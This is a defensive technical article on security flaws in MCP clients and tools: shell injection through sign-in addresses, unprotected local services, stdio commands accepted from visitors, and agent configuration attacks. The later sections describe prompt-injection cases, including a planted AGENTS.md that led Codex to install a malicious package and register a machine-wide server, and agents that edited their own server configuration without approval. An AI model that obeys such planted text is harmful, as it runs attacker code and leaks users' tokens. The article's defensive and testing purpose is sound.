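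WSL is worth testing separately. Programs there run on Linux, but the browser is usually on the Windows side, and `open` reaches it through Windows PowerShell. A developer might not expect this, because Linux opens addresses without a shell. According to The Hacker News, OpenCode was not vulnerable on macOS or ordinary Linux, so tests run only on those systems would not have caught the flaw.

The attack also needed the developer to start the sign-in. The Hacker News reports that this took the command `opencode mcp auth` or an equivalent request, and that configuring a server or opening a session was not enough. Poireault reports that the code ran without additional interaction or consent, which is consistent with this if "additional" means after the sign-in began. Still, a developer who adds a server that requires a sign-in will normally start one. mcp-remote was more exposed because it opened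 the address as soon as the client connected and was refused. The attacker could also be someone who acquired the server's domain after the developer added it.

Pillar Security advises other developers not to pass untrusted addresses through a shell at all, and to start the browser program with a list of arguments instead. Anomaly's fix did not go that far.

Cherry Studio, a desktop AI client, had also passed sign-in addresses to `open` (CVE-2025-54074). Obsidian Security reported the flaw; Veria Labs found it too but could not find a suitable security contact. The project patched it with strict-url-sanitise, the package mcp-remote uses. This package protects an application even if it still has an old version of `open`.

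### Restricting scripts in web clients

A content security policy (CSP) is a list of rules that a website sends to the browser with a page, including rules about where the page may load scripts from. A policy that allows script files only from the site's own server also makes the browser refuse to run scripts written directly into a page or into an address that starts with `javascript:`.

Veria Labs tested this by accident when OpenAI let users add their own MCP servers to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's code passed the server's sign-in address to `window.open`, much as use-mcp did, so Veria Labs expected the same attack to work. ChatGPT's policy blocked the script. Veria Labs then tried a `data:` address, which contains a whole web page, and the policy blocked that too.

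The Claude web application avoided the problem because its own server redirected the browser to the sign-in address, and browsers do not run `javascript:` addresses that arrive through a redirect. Veria Labs does not say whether Anthropic designed it that way for safety.

The ChatGPT result is good evidence that a strict content security policy can protect a client that doesn't check addresses. But it comes from only one site, and many sites weaken this protection by allowing some inline scripts for convenience. The policy also applies only inside a web page, so it has no effect on what the operating system does with an address that a desktop client passes to it.

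### What the specification and the official guidance require

Obsidian Security argued in 2025 that the MCP specification should give clearer rules for handling these addresses safely. The July 2026 revision does so only in part. Its page on sign-in security, *Authorization Security Considerations*, requires an authorization server to offer all its endpoints over HTTPS, but does not mention shells or how a client should open the authorization endpoint. It refers readers to *Security Best Practices* for two other attacks, which misuse tokens or consent, but not for this one.

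An attacker can meet the HTTPS requirement with a free certificate, and the OpenCode attack used an HTTPS address. A developer who followed that page in full but read nothing else could therefore have introduced the same flaw.

*Security Best Practices* covers the subject in detail. As of July 2026, Model Context Protocol requires clients there to:

- accept only `https`, with an exception for `http` on the user's own machine during development;
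- refuse `javascript:`, `data:`, `file:` and other dangerous schemes, preferably by listing the allowed ones;
- never use a shell to open an address, with `cmd.exe`, `sh` and PowerShell named as examples;
- validate and sanitise every address received from a server.

It also recommends a content security policy for web-based clients.

Several published fixes do not meet these rules. Google's 2025 fix for Gemini CLI still used PowerShell, and so does any client that uses version 11 of `open` on Windows, including OpenCode 1.18.33. Researchers have not reported a way to bypass either fix. But both depend on the escaping staying correct, and following the rule against shells removes that dependence.

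Under the guidance on sanitising, clients should reject addresses with special characters that a shell could interpret. This is hard to follow literally because those characters include ampersands, and almost every sign-in address contains several. A client could apply the rule to the endpoint before adding its own parameters, but a legitimate endpoint may already have parameters. A client that never uses a shell doesn't need this rule, and would do better to skip it than to reject legitimate sign-in pages.

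The guidance also recommends blocking private network addresses when a client fetches sign-in documents, mainly because a hostile address could make a client running on a server read internal data. On a developer's machine, the same block could cut off a company's internal sign-in page, so it is a poor default for the page that the browser opens.

### Which defence stops which attack

The table shows how well each defence protects against the three ways a sign-in address has caused harm. "No" means the defence does nothing against the attack, even if a developer implements it perfectly.

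| Defence | Shell command in an `https` address | `file:` or `smb:` address on a desktop | `javascript:` address in a web client | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only `http` and `https` | No | Yes | Yes | Did not stop the attack on Claude Code 1.0.53 |
| Refuse listed schemes in the SDK | No | Only schemes on the list | Yes | MCP Inspector and other tools inherit it |
| Replace `cmd.exe` with PowerShell | No | No | No | Failed in Claude Code 1.0.54 |
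| Escape the address for the shell | Yes, if complete | No | No | Gemini CLI, 2025 |
| Update `open` to version 11 | Yes | No | No | Closed the hole in OpenCode 1.18.33 |
| Open the address without a shell | Yes | No | No | Claude Code's final fix |
| Content security policy | No | No | Yes, if strict | Stopped the attack on ChatGPT |

No single defense in the table covers all three attacks. For a desktop client, the scheme check and an opener that doesn't use a shell together cover the listed attacks that apply to it. A web client needs the scheme check, plus a content security policy in case the check fails.

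### The order of checks

The order matters because each step relies on the one before. This function for Node.js follows the official guidance on schemes and shells:

```js
import { execFile } from "node:child_process";

const LOCAL = ["localhost", "127.0.0.1", "[::1]"];

function openSignInPage(address) {
  const url = new URL(address);
  const allowed =
    url.protocol === "https:" ||
    (url.protocol === "http:" && LOCAL.includes(url.hostname));
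  if (!allowed) throw new Error("Sign-in address refused");

  const openers = {
    win32: [`${process.env.SystemRoot}\\System32\\rundll32.exe`, "url,OpenURL"],
    darwin: ["/usr/bin/open"],
    linux: ["xdg-open"],
  };
  const [program, ...args] = openers[process.platform];
  execFile(program, [...args, url.href], (error) => {
    if (error) console.log("Open this page in a browser:", url.href);
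  });
}
```

1. **Parse the address.** `new URL` throws an error if the text is not an address. From then on the function uses only the parsed form, `url.href`, so the text it checks is the text it opens.
2. **Check the scheme.** The function accepts `https`, and `http` only for the user's own machine. Because every accepted address now starts with `http`, the program that receives it can't mistake it for a command-line option, which usually starts with a hyphen.
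3. **Choose the opener.** `win32` is the name Node.js uses for Windows, and `darwin` is its name for macOS. The Windows entry gives the full path because Windows may otherwise run a file called `rundll32.exe` from the current folder, and a coding agent's current folder is often a project that someone else wrote.
4. **Start it with the address as one argument.** The function itself starts no shell. On Linux, `xdg-open` is usually a shell script, so the client still depends on that script to handle its argument properly, as most Linux programs that open links do.
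5. **Fall back to the user.** If the opener fails, the function prints the address for the user to copy. This may happen under WSL, where Node.js reports Linux but `xdg-open` may be missing. It is better to ask the user to copy an address there than to reach for PowerShell.

These steps don't protect the user from a fake sign-in page. Obsidian Security notes that people tend to trust such a page because they trust the server that led them there. A client can help by showing the host name and getting the user's consent before opening the page.

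Developers can test an existing client on Windows and WSL without any harmful input. They can have a test server supply an address such as `https://example.com/?plan=a&price=$5` and check what reaches the browser. The client will add its own parameters, but `plan=a` and `price=$5` should arrive complete. If `$5` is missing, PowerShell has probably treated it as a variable. If the address stops after `plan=a`, `cmd.exe` has probably ended the command at the ampersand. An automated test can replace `execFile` with a function that records what it receives, then confirm that the program is not a shell and that the whole address is a single argument.

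## Securing the helper programs that run beside the client

Many agent tools run a small web service on the developer's own machine, and an attacker can sometimes reach it through the developer's browser. A test console shows its controls in a browser page, which can't start a program, so a local service does that. A desktop client listens on a local address so that the browser can deliver the code at the end of a sign-in. Some coding agents also offer a control interface, through which an editor or a web page can open a session, read files and run commands.

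Programmers often leave these helper programs without a password because the programs listen on 127.0.0.1 (`localhost`), which other computers can't reach. But the developer's browser is on the same machine and runs scripts from every site the developer visits.

Browsers restrict these scripts through the same-origin policy. An origin is a scheme, a host name and a port, so `http://localhost:3000` and `http://localhost:4096` are different origins. A script can send many kinds of request to another origin, but it can't read the reply unless the service at that origin gives permission in its headers, a mechanism called cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). An attacker doesn't need to read the reply if one request is enough to start a program. This kind of attack is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF).

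### MCP Inspector's unprotected proxy

MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing MCP servers, consists of a browser page and a local proxy that connects the page to the server under test. To test a stdio server, the page sends the proxy a command with its arguments, and the proxy starts the program. The quickstart guide for the official Python SDK encouraged developers to run `mcp dev`, which starts the Inspector by default.

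Before version 0.14.1, the MCP Inspector's proxy didn't check who sent a request. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how the security company Oligo started the Inspector by following the quickstart guide and then ran a command on the machine from a page on a public website. The developer only had to visit the page while the Inspector was running, so the attacker didn't need an MCP server. NVD's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to missing authentication and lists a CVSS severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

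One of the two ways Oligo reached the proxy was through 0.0.0.0, a placeholder address that some browsers passed on to the user's own machine. This bypassed the browsers' limits on requests from public sites to private addresses. Oligo had drawn attention to the problem in 2024, but Chromium and Firefox still hadn't fixed it in June 2025.

The other way was DNS rebinding, in which the attacker changes their domain name to point to the developer's own machine. The browser still treats the attacker's page and the local service as the same origin, so it lets the page send requests to the service and read the replies.

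Anthropic fixed the proxy by making it require a session token, a random secret that it generates when it starts, much as Jupyter notebooks do. The proxy also now checks two headers that browsers add to requests. `Host` contains the name the browser used to reach the service, which after a rebinding is still the attacker's domain. `Origin` contains the origin of the page that sent the request.

Oligo also found Inspector instances that anyone on the internet could reach. The token protects those instances, but the header checks don't, because an attacker's own program can send any header.

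Oligo reported the flaw on 18 April 2025, and Anthropic replied that another researcher had already reported it on 26 March. GitLab's copy of the maintainers' advisory credits Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable. NVD published its entry on 13 June, eleven weeks after the first report.

### A script in the page that had the token

Lumelsky's statement on 27 June that checking the origin dealt with attacks from the browser "completely" is true only of requests from other websites. Four days earlier, Veria Labs had reported an attack from the Inspector's own page.

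Like use-mcp, the page opened `javascript:` sign-in addresses, so a hostile server could run a script in the page. The script read the token from the page's own address and sent it to the proxy with a request to start a program. Veria Labs used this to start the calculator on Windows and says that macOS and Linux were vulnerable too. Obsidian Security, which found the same flaw, notes that the attack gets around defences against both CSRF and DNS rebinding. The proxy can't distinguish the request from a legitimate one because it has the right origin, host and secret.

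It would not have helped much if the Inspector had kept the token in a cookie that scripts can't read, because the browser would still have attached the cookie to the script's requests.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-58444* (2025), version 0.16.6 hardened the handling of addresses and stopped the script from running. The proxy could still start programs for the page, so any new way of running a script on the page would allow the same attack.

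GitHub's *MCP Inspector is Vulnerable to Potential Command Execution via XSS* (2025) gives this flaw a score of 8.6. The earlier flaw scored 9.4, partly because the developer only had to visit a web page, while this attack requires connecting to a hostile server. The scorers also counted harm to other systems for the earlier flaw but not for this one, which is hard to justify because both attacks run the attacker's commands under the same account.

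### OpenCode's control interface

OpenCode had a more powerful local service than the Inspector. According to GitHub's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026), the agent automatically started a control interface that had no password and could run shell commands, open terminal sessions and read files. The person who found the flaw, CVE-2026-22812, emailed the developers on 17 November 2025 and got no response. The advisory appeared on 13 January 2026.

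A website needed two requests to attack OpenCode. The first opened a session and obtained its identifier, and the second used the identifier to run a command. The same-origin policy would normally have hidden the identifier from the website, but OpenCode's CORS header allowed every origin to read its replies. The finder confirmed the attack in Firefox. Chrome, from version 142, may ask the user for permission before a site contacts the local network, so the protection depended on the developer's browser.

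The advisory also lists malicious programs on the same machine, such as a hostile npm package, as possible attackers. A program that already runs under the developer's account gains little from the attack, because it can run commands anyway. The risk is greater when another user shares the machine, or when a sandboxed program can reach the network but not the developer's files.

GitHub lists version 1.0.216 as the fix without describing the change. By March 2026, OpenCode's code no longer allowed every website, but it still allowed any page from `localhost` or 127.0.0.1, on any port. On a developer's machine, that can include test sites, documentation previews and other tools' consoles.

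A related flaw, CVE-2026-22813, was in OpenCode's web interface. GitHub's *Malicious website can execute commands on the local system through XSS* (2026) explains that a setting in the page's address could point the web interface to a different server. A malicious website could use this setting to run a script in the local page and then start processes through the control interface.

OpenCode's developers blocked this attack on 9 January 2026, without waiting for users to update, by changing the remote site that the local page loaded its files from. The advisory text published by Endor Labs, a software security company, still urges users to install version 1.1.10 because any future script flaw in the web interface would affect older versions. Version 1.1.10 turned off the web interface and the control interface by default.

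### The callback page

In March 2026, a researcher reported that a script could also reach the control interface through the page OpenCode shows at the end of a sign-in. When a sign-in fails, the authorization server sends the browser to the client's callback address with a description of the error. OpenCode inserted that description into the page without escaping it, so a hostile authorization server could include a script that the browser would run.

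This is a reflected form of cross-site scripting, in which a service takes text from a request and returns it as part of a page. These lines show the mistake with harmless text:

```js
const message = "Access <b>denied</b>";

`<p>${message}</p>`              // shows "denied" in bold
`<p>${escapeHtml(message)}</p>`  // shows the tags as ordinary text
```

If a server can make a word bold, it can probably add a script too. To escape text for a web page, a program replaces the characters that HTML treats as special:

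```js
function escapeHtml(text) {
  return text
    .replaceAll("&", "&amp;")
    .replaceAll("<", "&lt;")
    .replaceAll(">", "&gt;")
    .replaceAll('"', "&quot;")
    .replaceAll("'", "&#39;");
}
```

The ampersand has to come first, or the function would escape the ampersands that its other replacements add.

The control interface accepted any page from the local machine, so the script on the callback page could open a session and run a shell command without involving the language model. The same-origin policy should have prevented this, because the page and the interface used different ports. The developer would have seen only an ordinary "Authorization Failed" page. Chrome's permission prompt is unlikely to help, because it is meant for requests from outside the local machine.

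The published demonstration started OpenCode in its web mode, which turns on the control interface. Version 1.1.10 had turned the interface off by default two months earlier, so a developer who used only the terminal was probably safe from the command even if the script ran. According to the security policy in a fork of OpenCode, the server runs without authentication and only shows a warning unless the user sets a password, and securing it is the user's responsibility. With a password set, the script would still run, but the control interface would reject its requests.

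The flaw was still in OpenCode's code on 19 March 2026. A copy of the callback code in a fork of OpenCode, stored in June, still inserts the error text unescaped, but forks often lag behind, so OpenCode itself may have fixed the flaw by then. Version 1.18.33, from September, fixed the separate flaw in how OpenCode opened the browser on Windows. According to Poireault, Anomaly released that fix without a CVE or an advisory, so developers can't count on getting an advisory when the callback page is fixed. They can check the page by having a test authorization server return the error text `<b>test</b>`. If the word appears in bold, the page is still vulnerable.

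The fork's code also shows the error before checking that the callback belongs to a sign-in in progress. Any website could therefore send the browser to this page with its own error text while the callback service is running. Checking first would stop those websites but not a hostile authorization server, which receives the value needed to pass the check as part of the sign-in.

Other projects made the same mistake. OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, describes it in the callback page of FastMCP, a Python library for MCP. NVD's *CVE-2026-1721* describes it in Cloudflare's AI Playground, a hosted website, where an injected script could read the user's chat history and use their connected MCP servers. The Playground put the error text inside a script on the page, where HTML escaping is the wrong protection. The safest callback page contains only fixed text, like the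 one in the mcp-remote fork. The client can show the error details in its own window or in the terminal, after removing control characters.

### Which step each fix blocked

In all these attacks, the attacker gets a request or a script into the developer's browser, the browser reaches a local service, and the service starts a program. Most of the fixes blocked only one of these steps.

| Flaw | Fix | What it blocked | What stayed possible |
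|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-49596, MCP Inspector | Token and header checks (0.14.1) | Requests from other websites to the proxy | A script in the Inspector's page could start programs |
| CVE-2025-58444, MCP Inspector | Stricter address handling (0.16.6) | The script in the sign-in address | The page could still have the proxy start a program |
| CVE-2026-22812, OpenCode | Version 1.0.216 | Requests from arbitrary websites, judging by the code in March 2026 | Any page from the local machine could run commands |
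| CVE-2026-22813, OpenCode | Change to the remote files, then interface off by default (1.1.10) | The script in the web page, then access to the interface | Attacks on developers who turn the interface on |
| Callback page, OpenCode | None by 19 March 2026 | Nothing, though a password blocks the commands | A script in the page, and commands if there is no password |

Turning the interface off was the most effective of these changes because it also reduced the harm from the callback flaw, which became public later. The fixes that closed only one way into the browser did not reduce that harm.

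### Building a safer local service

1. Start no service unless the user asks for it, and stop it when the job is done. A callback service needs to run only during a sign-in.
2. Listen on 127.0.0.1 explicitly. If the code gives only a port number, as the fork's callback code does, Node.js accepts connections from other computers too. OpenCode's `--mdns` option also exposed the control interface to the local network.
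3. Require a random secret with every request that does something, and make this the default. An optional password protects only the people who set one. The secret should travel in a header that the page adds itself, because browsers attach cookies automatically, even to some requests that other sites cause.
4. Check both `Host` and `Origin` against exact values, including the port. `Origin` alone isn't enough, because browsers leave it out of ordinary page requests to the same origin, and after a DNS rebinding the attacker's page and the local service share one.
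5. Escape everything that comes from outside before it goes into a page, or leave it out. A strict content security policy can limit the damage if a programmer misses something.
6. Don't let a web page choose which program to start. The page can send the name of a server that the developer has already configured, and the service can look up the command.

Only the last step still limits the damage when a script running in the page has the secret. It makes a test console slightly less convenient, because the developer has to change a file or restart the tool to test a different command. But a developer who runs `mcp dev` has already named the server in the terminal, so the page rarely needs to supply a command.

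This restriction doesn't suit a coding agent's control interface, whose purpose is to run commands. The agent can instead ask for confirmation in the terminal, where a browser script can't answer.

The Node.js service below applies the steps to a console that can start two servers. `startFiles` and `startNotes` stand for functions elsewhere in the program that each start one fixed command.

```js
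import { createServer } from "node:http";
import { randomBytes } from "node:crypto";

const PORT = 6300;
const HOST = `127.0.0.1:${PORT}`;
const SECRET = randomBytes(32).toString("hex");
const ACTIONS = new Map([
  ["/start/files", startFiles],
  ["/start/notes", startNotes],
]);

createServer((req, res) => {
  const { host, origin, authorization } = req.headers;
  const allowed =
    host === HOST &&
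    (!origin || origin === `http://${HOST}`) &&
    authorization === `Bearer ${SECRET}`;
  if (!allowed) return res.writeHead(403).end("Refused");

  const action = req.method === "POST" && ACTIONS.get(req.url);
  if (!action) return res.writeHead(404).end("Not found");
  action();
  res.writeHead(202).end("Started");
}).listen(PORT, "127.0.0.1");
```

The service accepts requests without an `Origin` header so that command-line tools can use it, but those requests still need the secret. The example leaves out the console page, which the service can send without the secret if the page is fixed text. The program can pass the secret to the page by putting it after a `#` in the address it opens, because browsers don't include that part in requests.

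A developer can test the checks with `curl`, a command-line program that sends web requests, after copying the secret into the variable `SECRET`:

```sh
URL=http://127.0.0.1:6300/start/files
AUTH="Authorization: Bearer $SECRET"

curl -i -X POST "$URL"
curl -i -X POST -H "$AUTH" -H "Host: example.com" "$URL"
curl -i -X POST -H "$AUTH" -H "Origin: https://example.com" "$URL"
curl -i -X POST -H "$AUTH" "$URL"
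```

The first request has no secret, the second imitates DNS rebinding and the third imitates a request from another website. The service should answer all three with status 403 and start nothing. The last request should return 202, which confirms that the service isn't refusing everything.

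## Starting local servers: who sets the command and who approves it

A local service that starts only the servers a developer has configured is safe only if nobody else can write to the configuration. An attacker who can write a stdio server's entry can choose the program the client runs without needing command injection.

Other people can write the entry in several ways. A hosted service may accept one through a web form, a cloned repository may contain one, and a link on a web page may fill one in. An AI agent may also add one to its own configuration after reading text written by an attacker.

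### The program runs before the client knows what it is

In simplified form, a client built on the official Python SDK starts a server like this:

```python
server = StdioServerParameters(command="date", args=[])

async with stdio_client(server) as (read, write):      # date runs here
    async with ClientSession(read, write) as session:
        await session.initialize()                     # the error appears here
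```

`date` prints the date and exits. The client reports an error because it can't read the date as an MCP message, but by then the program has already run. If `command` had named a program that deletes files, the developer would have seen a similar error after losing the files.

OX Security, which sells software security tools, described this order in April 2026. According to the technical part of OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the official SDKs behave this way in every programming language, and libraries built on them, such as LangChain's MCP adapter, pass the command on unchanged.

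The SDK can't check whether a command starts an MCP server without running it, because a program shows that it speaks MCP by replying to messages. The application therefore has to check where the command came from, since only the application has that information. A developer can start an audit by finding every call that creates `StdioServerParameters`, or its equivalent in another language, and tracing who can set each value.

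OX Security suggested two changes to Anthropic. Developers could define the allowed commands in advance and let users pick from them, or the SDK could refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer set a parameter called `allow_unsafe_command_execution`. Programmers would then have to type the word "unsafe", and reviewers could search for the parameter, though it would not stop an attack on an application that sets it. Anthropic made neither change because it considers the behaviour intended.

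### Hosted services that took a command from a visitor

Several of OX's cases endanger the operator of a hosted service and its other users rather than a developer who connects to it. Letta, a platform for AI agents that keep a memory, let signed-in users add MCP servers through a web page. The page offered only remote servers, but the service behind it also accepted the stdio type. OX changed the type to stdio in one of its own requests and ran a command on Letta's production machines.

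DocsGPT, an open-source AI assistant, had the same gap (CVE-2026-26015). Both projects have fixed their hosted services, according to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*. A developer can test for this gap by sending the service a request that its page can't produce, with a harmless command such as `date`, and checking whether the service refuses it.

LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, openly displayed the stdio option. It also gave a session token to anyone who asked, so an attacker didn't need an account. LangFlow's developers designed it for local use, but OX found more than 900 copies reachable from the public internet. OX reported the flaw on 11 January 2026, and LangFlow's maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March.

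Requiring an account helps only if strangers can't get one. Bisheng, another AI platform, required users to sign in but let anyone register.

The same mistake can expose a developer's own computer. GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, runs locally and accepts server configurations through a web interface that requires no login. OX Security reports that a malicious web page could use this to run commands on the machine (CVE-2025-65720), much as public websites could through the MCP Inspector's proxy.

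### Why a list of allowed programs failed

Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, had tried to prevent such attacks by accepting only certain programs, including `npx`, and removing special characters from the input. OX got past both measures because `npx` has an option that makes it run any command line (CVE-2026-40933). The same technique worked on Upsonic, an agent framework with a similar list of allowed programs. Upsonic's maintainers responded by adding a warning in version 0.72.0.

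Blocking that one option would not have been enough, because anyone who can choose the arguments of `npx` can name a package they published themselves, and `python` will run whatever script it is given. A list of allowed programs therefore gives little protection unless it also fixes the arguments.

A list of allowed commands in the official SDKs would have to include `npx` and `python`, because ordinary servers start with them, so it would fail as Flowise's list did. The overview page of OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* suggests such a list, which OX expects to protect every downstream project instantly, but each project would first have to release a version with the new SDK.

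### Agents that edit their own configuration

The editor Windsurf kept its list of servers in a file that its agent could edit. In OX's attack, a developer visited an attacker's website and copied a prompt that looked legitimate. When Windsurf fetched the site, the site sent it different content, including an instruction to add a server. Windsurf changed the file without showing the developer the new contents, then immediately started the server.

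INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists Windsurf version 1.9544.26 as vulnerable and gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.0. The developer had to visit the site and use its prompt, so OX Security's description of the attack as "zero-click" is accurate only in the sense that Windsurf never asked for approval.

OX found that an attacker's text could also lead Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot to edit their server configuration. Those clients prompted the developer for approval before making the edit, but the developer might approve it without knowing what it contained.

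Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor, had the same weakness as Windsurf. Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that Kiro's agent could write to its server settings without approval, and Kiro then automatically reloaded the settings and started the new server. Amazon has since patched the flaw.

An approval prompt also fails if it describes the wrong action. Adversa AI, a security company, demonstrated an attack in which an agent asked for approval to copy a video file to a documentation folder. The destination was a link to the client's server configuration, and the "video" was a configuration entry. The developer approved the copy, and the attacker's server started at the next restart. A client can prevent this by following any links before it asks for approval and showing the file it will actually change.

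### The planted instructions that targeted Codex

In October 2026, Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, reported an attack of this kind on a customer's machine. The company's software had stopped a coding agent from installing a malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. According to Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the agent was following instructions in a text file in the customer's Downloads folder.

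The file was called `AGENTS.md`, a name projects use for files that give coding agents instructions, such as how to run the tests. According to *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex reads one from the user's home directory, one from the project's root folder, and any in the subfolders down to the one it is working in.

Nobody knew how the file had reached the customer's machine. Forever's explanation is that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but they don't treat a text file as a program.

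Forever ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine. Before starting on the user's task, Codex added a server called "project tools" to its own configuration and installed the package, according to Mynavi News' Japanese article *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Because that configuration applies to the whole machine, later Codex sessions in any folder also loaded the attacker's server.

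The attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Most attempts used a harmless substitute that only opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real package once. The planted file was 13 KB and read like engineering guidelines. Codex refused a short request to install the package, so the file's length and tone seem to have mattered.

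Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted after the user has worked there. Forever says that about half of its customers run an agent in Downloads. These customers are companies, so this does not mean that half of developers do so. Clubic's French article *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on customers' machines.

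The researchers also wrote a file for Claude Code, which was harder to fool. In about half the attempts, the agent changed a setting so that it sent its requests and the user's login token to the researchers' server. The researchers could then use the account, and their server could send back commands in the model's place.

A vendor could stop its agent from registering a server for the whole machine and still let it follow project instructions. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are supposed to follow the instructions in their folder. That is a fair account of why an agent reads the file, but following project instructions doesn't require the ability to register a server for the whole machine.

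### Configuration that arrives with a repository or a link

A team can commit its server list to a repository so that everyone who clones it gets the same tools. Claude Code reads such a list from `.mcp.json`. But any contributor can add a command that will run on colleagues' machines. *Caught in the Hook*, a report from the security company Check Point (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), argues that reviewers may not notice because they tend to treat configuration files as settings, not code.

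Attackers already use project files this way. Google Cloud describes what looked like a coding challenge but contained a malicious `tasks.json`, a file that code editors read when a developer opens a project. Security scanners missed the file for several days. It defined editor tasks, not MCP servers, so it doesn't show that attackers have used `.mcp.json`, but both kinds of file can start a program on the developer's machine.

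Check Point Research found a similar flaw in the command-line version of Codex. A repository could direct Codex to a configuration folder inside the repository, and Codex then started the servers listed there at launch, without asking the user.

Other entries come from public server directories or from "install" links on web pages. OX submitted a test server to 11 directories, and nine accepted it. With an install link, the client's confirmation dialog is the developer's only chance to notice a problem.

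### What the protocol requires of an install dialog

The project that maintains MCP addressed install links in SEP-1024, one of the numbered proposals through which it changes the standard. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, wrote the proposal in July 2025, and it now has final status. Before a client with one-click installation runs any command to install or configure a local server, it must:

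- show the exact command without shortening it, along with all arguments and parameters;
- warn clearly that the operation may be dangerous;
- require a deliberate act of approval, such as clicking a button;
- let the user cancel, and stop if the user doesn't agree.

The proposal applies only to one-click installation. It doesn't cover a server list in a cloned repository or an entry that an agent writes. Most of the attacks on developers' machines described here use one of those two routes.

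Delimarsky lists three remaining risks: users may approve a malicious command despite the warning, attackers may write commands that look legitimate, and clients may implement the rules badly. Researchers have since found examples of each problem or shown how it could arise.

### A dialog that left out half the settings

Delimarsky's proposal cited VS Code as a client that already had a consent dialog. Oasis Security's *Envade* (May 2026) reported that VS Code's dialog for install links displayed five fields, including the command and its arguments, but also saved `env`, `envFile`, `headers`, `cwd` and `dev` without showing them.

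The first two set environment variables. Some programs act on these before running their own code, and one such variable can make Node.js load an extra file. An attacker could therefore offer a real, well-known server with the right command and arguments, and still run their own code first. In Oasis's test, the attack needed only two clicks, on a crafted link and on "Install", and the code ran the next time the server started.

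The hidden `headers` field allowed an attack that needed no code execution. A link could add the attacker's login details to a remote server's entry. The developer's agent would then work inside the attacker's account on that service, and the attacker could read whatever the agent sent.

Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-41613, in VS Code 1.119.1, whose new dialog shows `env`, `envFile` and `headers`. Oasis doesn't list `cwd` among the fields shown. `cwd` sets the folder the server starts in, which can determine what runs if the command uses a relative file path.

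SEP-1024 doesn't mention environment variables, so a developer could read "all arguments and parameters" as covering only the command line and build a dialog similar to the one Oasis defeated. Cursor showed environment variables in its install dialog and warned when an entry came from outside, so showing them was practical.

### Trust prompts for a cloned repository

Command-line agents usually ask whether the developer trusts a folder before loading its configuration. In all four agents that Adversa AI's *TrustFall* compared, a repository could approve its own servers, which started as soon as the developer accepted this prompt.

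| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes, I trust this folder |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI gives the developer the most information, but the default answer in every prompt is to accept, so pressing Enter starts the servers.

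Claude Code's folder trust prompt has become less informative. Check Point reported in July 2025 that a repository could run commands through hooks, which Claude Code runs at set points in a session. Anthropic responded with a prompt that warned about commands in `.mcp.json`. According to Adversa, that prompt also let developers trust the folder while keeping its servers off. Version 2.1 replaced it with a general question about whether the developer created or trusts the project.

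Check Point had also found a way around the better prompt (CVE-2025-59536). Two settings let a project approve its own servers in advance, and Claude Code accepted them from a file in the repository. When Donenfeld and Vanunu tested this with a command that opened a calculator, the calculator appeared on top of the trust prompt before they could answer. In September 2025, Anthropic made servers wait for the developer's answer. The fix did not stop repositories from using the two settings, and Adversa's attack depends on them.

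Claude Code is stricter with a setting that turns off permission checks for the agent's own tools. If a repository contains that setting, Claude Code shows a separate red warning with "No, exit" selected by default. Adversa argues that starting an unknown program deserves at least the same warning. The comparison is reasonable because the agent's tools run only when the model decides to use them, while a server's code runs at startup.

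It is unknown how many developers read these prompts. Gal Weizman of Forever Security argues that they offer "zero protection" because an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'", according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). This is a practitioner's opinion, not a measurement, but a prompt that offers only full trust or an unusable tool pushes people towards accepting. The old Claude Code prompt avoided this by letting developers disable only the servers.

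Automated jobs may have no approval prompt. Anthropic's official GitHub action runs Claude Code on a build server, where nobody is present to answer a prompt, and enables a project's servers automatically. In a test on its own repository, Adversa AI added a server to `.mcp.json` and received the job's environment variables, including a secret it had planted. Someone who submits a pull request could do the same if the job runs on their branch. Adversa advises against running Claude Code this way on untrusted pull requests.

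### Approvals that outlive the command

Someone can change a server's command after a developer has approved it. Until July 2025, Cursor would run the new command without asking for approval again. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor identified an approved server by its name and did not check whether the command had changed. An attacker who could write to a shared repository could commit a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. The new command ran each time the colleague opened the project.

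INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier as affected. Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July, 13 days after Check Point's report. In Check Point's tests of that version, any change to the entry, even an added space, triggered the approval prompt again.

Claude Code ties its approval to the folder. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) demonstrated the consequence with a copy of the open-source project Bootstrap. A maintainer who trusted the folder months ago switches to a contributor's branch to review it and opens Claude Code. The branch contains a new `.mcp.json`, and the server listed there starts before the maintainer types anything, even if they haven't signed in.

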